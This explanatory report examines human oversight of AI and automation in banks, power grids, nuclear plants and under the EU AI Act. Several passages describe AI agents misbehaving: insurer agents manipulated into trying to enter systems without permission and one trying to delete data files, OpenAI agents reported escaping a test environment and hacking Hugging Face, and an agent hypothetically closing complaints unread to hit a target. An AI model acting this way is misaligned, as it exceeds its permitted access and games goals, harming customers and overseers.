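How a bank enforces an approval requirement also affects its reliability. A written instruction to ask before paying works only if the agent recognises the situation and follows the instruction. If the payment system rejects any large transfer that lacks an employee's approval, the control works even when the agent has misunderstood its task.

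DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), citing the FSB's final guidance, reports that testers at a large life insurer could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. An instruction to ask for approval first offers little protection against an attacker who can make the agent ignore its instructions. The FSB draft recommends giving each agent only the access it needs for its task, which limits the damage whatever the agent tries to do.

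### The end of the "synthetic employee"

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It strengthened the advice on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the technology's particular risks, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Policymakers had also become more worried about AI systems evading safeguards since July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

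The final version calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Each firm still has to define the specific conditions, such as an amount of money or a type of customer record.

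The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some practical value because an agent, like a new clerk, can have its own identity in the bank's systems, a defined job, a spending limit and a manager who is accountable for it.

A manager relies on a clerk to understand much that nobody has written down. If she asks him to reduce the number of open complaints, he knows not to close them unread. The final guidance tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent given the same instruction might close the complaints unread, because that would also reduce the number.

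An agent can also change faster than an employee. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities may change if it gets new tools or prompts. Suppose a bank approves an agent to answer questions about loans and later connects it to the system that changes repayment dates. The agent's original approval triggers may not mention repayment dates, because it could not change those dates when staff wrote the list. The bank should therefore review the triggers whenever it adds a tool, as European trading firms must review material changes to a live algorithm.

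### Singapore's rules for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* gives two deadlines for meeting them.

| Date | Sections | What MAS expects |
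|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight by the board, an inventory of AI uses and an assessment of their risks |
| 7 October 2028 | 5 and 6 | Controls throughout the life of each system, with the staff and technology to run them |

Human oversight is part of the second phase, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. The November 2025 draft proposed a 12-month transition, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) reports, so firms have gained an extra year for human oversight.

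Assessing risk first is logical because a bank needs the assessment to decide how closely to supervise a system. The assessment has to consider how much autonomy the bank gives the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The drawback is that a Singapore bank could rate an agent as highly autonomous in October 2027 and have another year before MAS expects it to meet the guidelines' standards for supervising it.

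Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as when AI drafts emails or summarises notes of internal meetings. They would probably be enough for an agent that drafts an email for an employee to send, but probably not for one that sends the same email to 5,000 customers.

MAS has also worked on a framework specifically for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the software is running, so the checks apply to the agent's actions as they happen. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) mentions wealth management and client engagement as areas where agents could face more checks before they carry out a task.

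SAFR covers three matters, according to Fintech News Singapore: how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when it brings in a person, and what it records about consequential decisions. For the agent that refunds card payments, a bank might apply them like this:

- **Authorising.** Before each refund, the bank's system checks that the agent may issue refunds and that the amount matches a real payment on the customer's account.
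- **Escalating.** The system holds any refund above €200 until an employee approves it.
- **Recording.** The system stores the payment, the agent's reason, the limit in force at the time and the name of anyone who approved the refund.

The employee is in the loop for a refund of €250 and out of the loop for one of €80, even though the same agent handles both. The record lets a reviewer find out later which arrangement applied and look for patterns, such as an unusual number of refunds for exactly €200.

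MAS has not committed to making SAFR mandatory. When asked whether it might, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, replied that the regulator would develop good practices and toolkits with the industry while reviewing its expectations. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

### How many approvals people can handle

Banks gave AI little independence until recently. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports a later survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of financial sector respondents said they were actively adopting agents. Of all respondents, 29% were running pilots and 23% had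 gone further.

The two surveys can't be compared to show a trend, because the first counted uses of AI and the second counted respondents. A respondent with one small pilot counts towards the 52%. But agents may soon work for longer without supervision. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to introduce agents in 2026 that could run for hours. The bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, added that agents running for longer were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

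When software speeds up a process, human approval can become the part that takes the most staff time. One insurer in the FSB draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view on whether it would insure someone. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, compared with one to three days when staff did it, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. If each review takes ten minutes, the team spends about 667 hours a month on reviews, which is full-time work for roughly four people. Cutting each review to one minute would save most of that time, but reviewers would then have little time to find a mistake.

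Triggers reduce the number of reviews. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 1% of them wrong. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours a day. If only the 50 refunds above €200 need approval, reviewing takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. The agent would make nine or ten mistakes a day among the other 950, at a cost of no more than about €2,000. A bank might reasonably accept that loss, but the €200 limit does not contain a mistake that exposes a customer's data.

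Fifty approvals a day can still lead to *approval fatigue*, in which a person stops examining requests after many have turned out to be fine. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system had seen only ten correct ones first, while an employee supervising a good agent may see hundreds of sound requests before a bad one.

The FSB draft recommends investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls "rubber-stamping". Consistent approval is a useful warning sign but hard to interpret. If 1% of requests are wrong, a careful employee who reviews 50 a day will have nothing to reject on about six days out of ten. On those days, her record looks the same as that of a colleague who approves everything without reading it. The chance that she finds nothing to reject in 250 requests is about 8%, so by then their records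 should start to differ.

If the agent improves and gets only one request in 1,000 wrong, that chance rises to 78%. Approval rates then tell the bank much less, and the employee has the least reason to pay attention. The bank could test her by occasionally adding a request it knows to be wrong and seeing whether she stops it, though a person would have to make sure that none of these requests went through. The FSB also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. Measuring only how many requests they clear in an hour encourages them to rush.

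### Objections to fixed requirements

Financial firms generally want to choose their own triggers. GFMA (2026), a global trade association for financial markets, welcomed the FSB's work but objected to turning its recommended practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, strongly supported the aims of MAS's draft guidelines. Other firms commenting on the draft asked whether they could keep their existing governance structures and whether basic policies would be enough for some uses.

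The regulators largely agreed. MAS lets firms use existing structures instead of a special AI committee if these provide adequate oversight, and expects controls in proportion to the risk. The FSB calls its 12 practices a menu, not an international standard, and expects less of smaller firms and less risky uses. Even so, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors treat banks. A bank that ignores a voluntary practice may therefore have to explain its choice to its supervisor.

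The firms are right that one fixed threshold would work badly. If every payment above €1,000 needed approval, a small savings bank might have a few requests a day, while a bank serving large companies would have thousands. Staff at the larger bank would soon stop reading them. A fixed threshold would also miss harm that doesn't involve money.

A bank that sets its own approval triggers saves staff time by setting them high. A banking supervisor can check for this without prescribing a number if the bank keeps records of what its agents do. The supervisor could ask how often each trigger stopped an action and how many of those actions staff rejected, then read a sample of the actions that fell just short of needing approval. If the sample contains many mistakes, the trigger is too high.

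## Power grids and nuclear plants

A power grid allows much less time for human review than a bank's payment system, which can hold a refund until an employee approves it. Generators must supply almost exactly as much electricity as customers use from one second to the next, so grid companies give the fastest tasks to automatic devices and leave people the ones that allow a few minutes' thought.

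### Four layers of grid control

Grid operators have to keep frequency and voltage within limits. *Frequency*, the rate at which the current alternates, is the same across a whole interconnected grid and drops when generation falls short of demand. In eastern North America, losing 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly one large nuclear reactor, lowers it by about 0.03 hertz, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation of the 2003 blackout. *Voltage* varies from place to place. Operators manage it with *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

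| Layer | Speed | What acts | Who sets its limits | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | Devices that disconnect a line or generator when a measurement passes a set value | Engineers at grid and power companies, under grid rules | Not before the disconnection |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds | Software that raises and lowers the output of power plants | The grid operator, under shared standards | Yes, by switching to manual control, but nobody sees each adjustment first |
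| Switching and redispatch | Minutes | Operators in a control room | Grid rules and company procedures | Yes, since nothing happens without them |
| Market and maintenance planning | Hours to years | Traders, planners and repair crews | Companies and regulators | Yes, at many points |

A relay protects a power line much as a fuse protects a house. A short circuit can damage equipment before anyone can read a warning, so people are out of the loop for each disconnection (a *trip*) and control the relay by choosing its settings.

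Automatic generation control works more like an insulin pump. If it sends a new signal every four seconds, it makes 21,600 adjustments a day, 75 times as many as the pump. An operator can be on the loop for a ten-minute series of these adjustments but is out of the loop for any single one.

Operators open and close lines, and they *redispatch* power plants by ordering some to produce more and others less. In 2003, American rules gave them at most 30 minutes after a failure to restore the grid's ability to survive another. They could also cut scheduled electricity trades, but this usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect. The last resort was *load shedding*, cutting off some customers to save the supply of the rest. A grid company can leave load shedding to its operators or set relays to do it automatically.

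Decisions in the slowest layer of control can determine what the fastest layer does. FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, cleared the vegetation under its lines on a five-year cycle and inspected the lines from the air twice a year. If its crews left a tree standing, the tree could grow until it caused a short circuit, and a relay would then trip the line.

### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, three of FirstEnergy's main lines hit overgrown trees within 36 minutes. None was carrying more than its emergency limit. The blackout that followed left 50 million people across the northeastern United States and Ontario without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

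| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low, but the grid is stable | The alarm software stops working, and no alarm reports this |
| 14:32 | A line shared with a neighbouring company, AEP, has briefly tripped | AEP calls, but the operators see no alarm and don't follow it up |
| 15:05 | The first main line trips | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The second main line trips | No alarm |
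| 15:41 | The third main line trips | AEP calls again at 15:45 |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are overloading and tripping | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth main line, Sammis-Star, trips | The operators can no longer stop the blackout |

The alarm software had stalled while processing a single alarm. When its server failed, the still-stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds to update. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the servers and restarted one of them, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

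The operators assumed the grid was fine because they saw no alarms. When callers from a nuclear plant and elsewhere reported strange readings, one operator thought it might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 a colleague finally told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating.

Data about the grid still reached FirstEnergy's computers, which passed it on correctly to AEP and to MISO, the regional coordinator. MISO could have warned FirstEnergy, but MISO's analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic timer to fix a fault, forgotten to switch it back on, and gone to lunch. AEP's staff knew more than FirstEnergy's about some of the failures, but only FirstEnergy's operators could cut off customers in Cleveland and Akron.

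The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load in that area before Sammis-Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, so its operators had to decide whether to shed load, and the harm came from their inaction.

### The hour they had

The time between the first main line's trip and Sammis-Star's was 60 minutes. Suppose that with working alarms an operator would have needed one minute to notice the first trip, 15 to check the situation and decide, and 15 to disconnect customers:

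1 + 15 + 15 = 31 minutes < 60 minutes.

In fact, FirstEnergy's staff did not clearly recognise a possible emergency until about 15:45, 40 minutes after the first trip. With the same assumptions for the other two steps,

40 + 15 + 15 = 70 minutes > 60 minutes.

The Task Force also warns that by 15:46 it may already have been too late for load shedding to help, which would shorten the window to 41 minutes. An operator with working alarms would still have met that deadline under these assumptions. But the assumed 15 minutes for disconnecting customers is optimistic, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of them remotely and had to send staff out for the rest.

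Some of the neighbours did have the information but chose a remedy that was too slow. When the second main line tripped, the third became overloaded, and it tripped nine and a half minutes later. AEP noticed the overload and asked for cuts in electricity trades after about three minutes. These cuts would have needed at least another 30 minutes to take effect, and the investigators calculated that they would barely have reduced the overload.

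Load shedding would also have been a hard decision. The 1,500 MW was about 22% of the Cleveland-Akron area's peak demand that year. An operator would have had to cut off that much power deliberately, based on phone calls that conflicted with the data on her screens. If the calls had been wrong, she would have caused an unnecessary blackout.

The final trip, on the Sammis-Star line, shows how a relay can act on a misleading measurement. The relay checked for short circuits by dividing the line's voltage by its current. The line had not touched a tree, but it was so overloaded that the result was as low as a short circuit would have produced. The relay followed its settings, but disconnecting the line started the uncontrollable part of the blackout.

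NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body that sets North American reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. This is fair because FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and the company could have installed a separate warning for the loss of the alarm system, which would have alerted operators that they needed to check their screens by hand.

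### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage was too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E on the official investigation, calls it the first blackout of this kind and Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects around Granada |
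| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects around Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The voltage across the peninsula reached zero at 12:33:30, according to the Spanish government committee's *Report of the committee for the analysis of the circumstances* (2025).

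The generators had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. As each one disconnected, the voltage rose further, and relays disconnected more generators. Many wind and solar farms could not counteract the rise because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could lower the voltage with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff connected and disconnected them manually. At 12:32 about 58% of this capacity was in use. Power Magazine reports that staff had disconnected some of the rest in the preceding minutes because the voltage was then too low.

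The operators had 24 seconds between the first large loss of generation, of 355 MW, and the separation from France and Morocco. An operator who took five seconds to notice the loss and ten to choose a reactor would have had nine left to connect it. She would also have had to recognise the loss as the start of a collapse. If she had waited for the next loss, at 12:33:16, she would have had five seconds to do all of this.

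Perfect alarms would have given FirstEnergy's staff in Ohio most of an hour to act, but they would have given Red Eléctrica's staff in Spain only 24 seconds. A person cannot respond to a collapse that fast, even with better information. Automatic load shedding could have helped in Ohio even if nobody had noticed the line trips, so automation can sometimes make up for missing information.

### Automation that could not help

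Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed during the collapse but did not stop it, because cutting off customers compensates for too little generation. It also reduces the flow on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A fast automatic response is useful only if engineers have foreseen the type of failure, and ENTSO-E now recommends updating defence plans to handle rapid changes in voltage.

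Automatic switching of the shunt reactors might have been more useful. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the final report shows that a lack of automation contributed. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued soon after the blackout that its reactors had worked correctly but were unsuited to the job, because they can't adjust continuously as a power plant can. It blamed generators that had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required.

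Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the generators, but the later investigation partly supports its account. Some conventional power plants failed to meet the requirements. The rules were also weak, since they didn't specify how quickly these plants had to respond and set no financial penalty for breaking them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of many factors, so automatic reactors alone might not have prevented it.

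The voltage limits set in advance left almost no room for error. Red Eléctrica could run its main lines at up to 435 kilovolts (kV), compared with 420 kV in Portugal. But Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The margin between normal operation and disconnection was therefore 0 to 5 kV. With Portugal's limit, it would have been 15 to 20 kV. Many relays also had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

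Operators had too little time to act in the last 24 seconds, but they had two hours if the decision process is counted from the first significant voltage swings, which began at about 10:30. They reacted to those swings, and connecting reactors helped to hold the voltage steady until 12:32. But according to pv magazine, they could not see in real time how far the reactive power that generators supplied fell short of what the grid needed.

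### The nuclear regulator's levels

Nuclear plants also have a reactor protection system for emergencies, which acts by itself when a measurement such as temperature or pressure passes a fixed limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts this as automation rather than autonomy. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027, calls a system *automated* if it follows rules that people wrote in advance, and *autonomous* if training an algorithm on data determines both what the system does and the point at which it does it.

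The plan sets out five "notional" levels for AI in commercial nuclear plants. The last column adds the loop labels.

| Level | NRC's name | What the AI does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI Not Used | Nothing | Depends on the plant's other automation |
| 1 | Insight | Assists with tasks that would not affect plant safety, security or control | In the loop for decisions the AI assists |
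| 2 | Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out | In the loop |
| 3 | Operation | Makes decisions and conducts operations under human oversight | On the loop, if the person can act in time |
| 4 | Fully Autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight | Out of the loop |

The levels reflect both the stakes of a decision and the person's role in it. A person makes the decision at both level 1 and level 2, but mistakes at level 2 could endanger the plant. At level 3, the person's role changes from carrying out recommendations to supervising a machine that acts. An engineer who knows only that a system is at level 1 knows the stakes are low, but may not know whether a business process runs without approval.

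A conventional protection system is at level 0, although no person approves its actions. The NRC's distinction between automation and autonomy still makes sense, because an inspector can read a fixed limit and ask why someone chose it. A threshold learned in training is harder to inspect and may be harder to correct. Classifying systems only by whether a person is in the loop would put conventional and trained systems in the same category.

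The NRC expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny, but the levels are not a licensing rule. In October 2024, the agency completed a review of gaps in its regulations, NRC records show. Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, said the review found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

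Supporting guidance may need more work. Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of recommendations for keeping a control room's air clean and radiation low enough for people during an accident. If AI ran the plant without people there, the guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment.

Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* covers the NRC's own use of AI. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so a "super intelligence" system in a new NRC document could be an ordinary monitoring tool at level 1.

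### Europe's three modes for grids, trains and aircraft

AI4REALNET, a research project with EU funding, is developing AI for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include the French grid operator RTE and its Dutch-German counterpart TenneT. Politecnico di Milano, another partner, describes three modes:

- full human control, with help from AI;
- "co-learning" between AI and people;
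- full control by AI that people have certified as trustworthy.

In the AI-assisted mode, an operator makes the final decision, so she is in the loop. Under certified AI control, people approve the system before it enters service, much as European trading firms approve an algorithm before launch. People may then be out of the loop for the system's individual actions.

Co-learning describes how people and software improve, so it doesn't correspond to a loop label such as "human in the loop". An operator might teach an AI system by correcting its proposals before they take effect or by reviewing its actions the next morning. Both could count as co-learning, but only the first would let the operator stop a mistake.

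The project's framework, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), adds a regulatory officer who checks whether decisions meet agreed standards. If the officer had to check each decision before it took effect, the time she took would also count towards the intervention window. Such checks could work for a maintenance plan but not for a line that will trip in ten minutes.

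According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, AI4REALNET has drawn up 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. The tests include simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and measure operators' workload and trust as well as the software's reliability. These measurements are a better basis for choosing a mode than accuracy alone, since an accurate assistant can still overload the person who has to check it. The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for some AI in critical infrastructure.

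### An assistant that answers in three seconds

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant built from an AI agent that its developers first trained to run a grid by itself. They then put a person in the loop by changing how the agent's output is used.

1. A monitoring program compares the state of the grid with its limits and looks for unexpected events, such as the loss of a line.
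2. The agent recommends possible actions, with a projection of how each would affect the grid.
3. The operator examines them and confirms the best one.
4. The system carries out that action, and the monitoring program checks the result.

In the developers' demonstration, the assistant produced recommendations in less than three seconds, which is fast enough for an operator who has minutes to decide. That result doesn't show whether operators choose better actions with the assistant than without it.

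An assistant this fast would have left operators in Ohio nearly the whole hour to read its recommendation, confirm it and switch the equipment. Operators in Spain would have had 21 of the 24 seconds. An operator could meet a 21-second deadline only by approving almost at once, and her approval would then add little more human control than the signatures of Cigna's doctors did.

The assistant would also need correct data. After the first line tripped in Ohio, one of MISO's monitoring tools still treated it as available, so it did not predict the overload that the next trip would cause. An AI assistant using the same outdated data could have quickly given advice that was just as wrong.

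### What grid companies use in 2026

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission grid company has deployed in its control room. It shows evidence for and against several possible actions, so the operator has to compare them rather than accept or reject a single recommendation. This is meant to make operators less likely to trust the software too much or too little. A grid company could test whether it works by giving operators cases in which the most attractive option is wrong, as the mammography researchers did with radiologists.

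AI4REALNET is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its partners were still testing the software and planned to combine the components at RTE in April, according to AI4REALNET (2026). They also planned further releases up to March 2027.

Researchers are also building AI agents that operate engineering software for people. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents that help with grid studies, in which engineers run repeated simulations under different assumptions. An agent can try more combinations of assumptions than a person could by hand. A mistake in a study is less urgent than one in live control, because people have time to check the study before acting on it.

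*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews several such agents, including some that analyse the grid in response to plain-language requests and one that proposes remedies for overloads. Many developers connect the agent to a *solver*, a program that calculates how electricity would flow after a proposed change. The solver can reveal that a change would overload a line before an operator sees the proposal. This check resembles a hard limit on a share order, but it depends on an accurate model of the grid.

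### From approving actions to supervising them

The first argument for giving AI more freedom is that people's time is scarce. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the shift to cleaner energy is making grids more complex, while engineers still search for remedies largely by hand. In air traffic, the main limit on capacity is how much airspace controllers can monitor. Traffic is projected to grow by 2% a year, or about 22% in ten years, which would require about 22% more controllers if each handled only as many flights as today.

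Suppose a grid has 40 minor overloads in a day and an operator needs six minutes to review the proposed remedy for each, so the reviews take four hours. If the software could correct 35 of them on its own, within limits people set, she would spend half an hour on the other five and have more time to look for unusual problems. She would be on the loop for the 35 if she could still stop a correction before it did harm.

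This arrangement requires the software to recognise the five cases that need her. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a proposal by Marot and others for an agent that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. An early alarm gives the operator time to understand the situation before she takes over. But an agent can be confidently wrong, and then she would get no warning, as happened to FirstEnergy's operators when their alarms failed.

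The main objection is that operators will lose practice. An operator who used to solve 40 overloads a day would now solve five, probably the hardest. This loss of practice is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation, and it is especially serious on a grid because a control room may go for years without a major emergency.

The Ohio blackout supports the objection only in part. FirstEnergy's operators still did much of the work by hand, but they had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. Keeping people in the loop for routine decisions may preserve their routine skills, but it doesn't teach them when to cut power to a fifth of a city.

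Simulators can provide that practice whatever level of automation a company chooses. Picault and Goubet expect AI agents to make simulation tools easier for trainees to use, which could help because experienced operators have little time to teach newcomers. But if the agent runs the simulation and explains the answer, trainees may learn to use the software without learning to judge the grid themselves.

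AI4REALNET's framework includes a form of assistance called "animation", in which the software requires the operator to reflect or contribute. For example, she might have to predict which line will overload next before the software shows its own forecast. This would take time, so it suits quiet shifts better than emergencies. A company could also have operators work some quiet shifts without the assistant, and use the simulator to rehearse a simultaneous failure of the assistant and the alarms.

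## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The same rule on human oversight will soon apply to power companies, hospitals and banks in Europe. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. It doesn't set levels of automation or mention a "human in the loop". The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements.

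### What the maker and the user must do

The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, which develops it or puts it on the market, from its *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider to design for oversight by building measures into the system where technically feasible, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures must give the people who oversee the system five abilities. The right-hand column applies these abilities to the loan officer at Bank A, who confirms or rejects the software's proposals.

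| Ability | Example at Bank A |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that the score is unreliable for people who have just moved to the country |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She reads the file before she looks at the proposed refusal |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 86% is an estimated chance of repayment, not a grade |
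| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants a loan that the software proposed to refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts the scoring when it reads every payslip as zero, and applications wait for staff |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A factory robot might need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

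The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk even when used as instructed. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, but it still has to appoint competent overseers. An organisation chart is not enough to prove this, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, and neither article sets a minimum time for each case, a gap the Act shares with the American rules on insurance denials.

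Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. The rate stays at one in ten if the second checker just agrees with the first. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

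### Which systems the rules cover

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and that an outside body must assess before sale. Or its intended purpose may be on the Act's list of uses, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure and essential services.

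| Example | Why it is high-risk | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that diagnoses eye disease | It is a regulated medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that assesses whether people are creditworthy | It serves a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that helps keep a power grid safe | It serves a listed use, if its intended purpose fits | 2 December 2027 |

Most AI medical devices fall under the first route. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that only a narrow group could fall outside it, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. An automated insulin pump would probably fall under the first route if its dosing algorithm counts as AI under the Act. Share trading is not among the eight areas.

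Before deployers first use an AI system for credit, the Act also requires them to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and to describe the human oversight measures, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

A company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a real human contribution can take a decision outside the rule. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about someone, and this extends to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A lender therefore couldn't avoid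 the rules by having one agent collect an applicant's records, a second score her and a third draft the refusal, and then claiming that each did only minor work.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed them by 16 months. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

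Medical technology companies had lobbied to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but the final compromise left them under both that law and the AI Act. Machinery makers did get the equivalent arrangement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will move into the EU's machinery law.

Companies still have little official detail on what good oversight looks like. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems. It intends to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor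 Secure Privacy.

European standards bodies are also writing technical standards. In 2024 Sterz and colleagues described this work as at an early stage and limited to a few general guidelines. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, based on the June 2024 text.

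### Whether the law requires a person in the loop

Many people describe Article 14 as a rule that puts a human in the loop. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, tells her readers that they are probably that human. The article's wording gives some support to the common description. Its provision on automation bias singles out systems that supply "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", and a person who takes the decision herself is in the loop.

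Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight requires the power to correct a process from outside. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. A bank officer who must approve every refusal but never reads the files does not meet this definition. A supervisor who notices a run of strange refusals and stops the software does, even if no single refusal requires her approval.

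The two-person check supports their interpretation. It is an approval gate because it forbids any action until people confirm the match. Legislators included such a gate in Article 14 for only one kind of system. However, Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms, and courts have not had a chance to settle the question because the rules don't apply yet.

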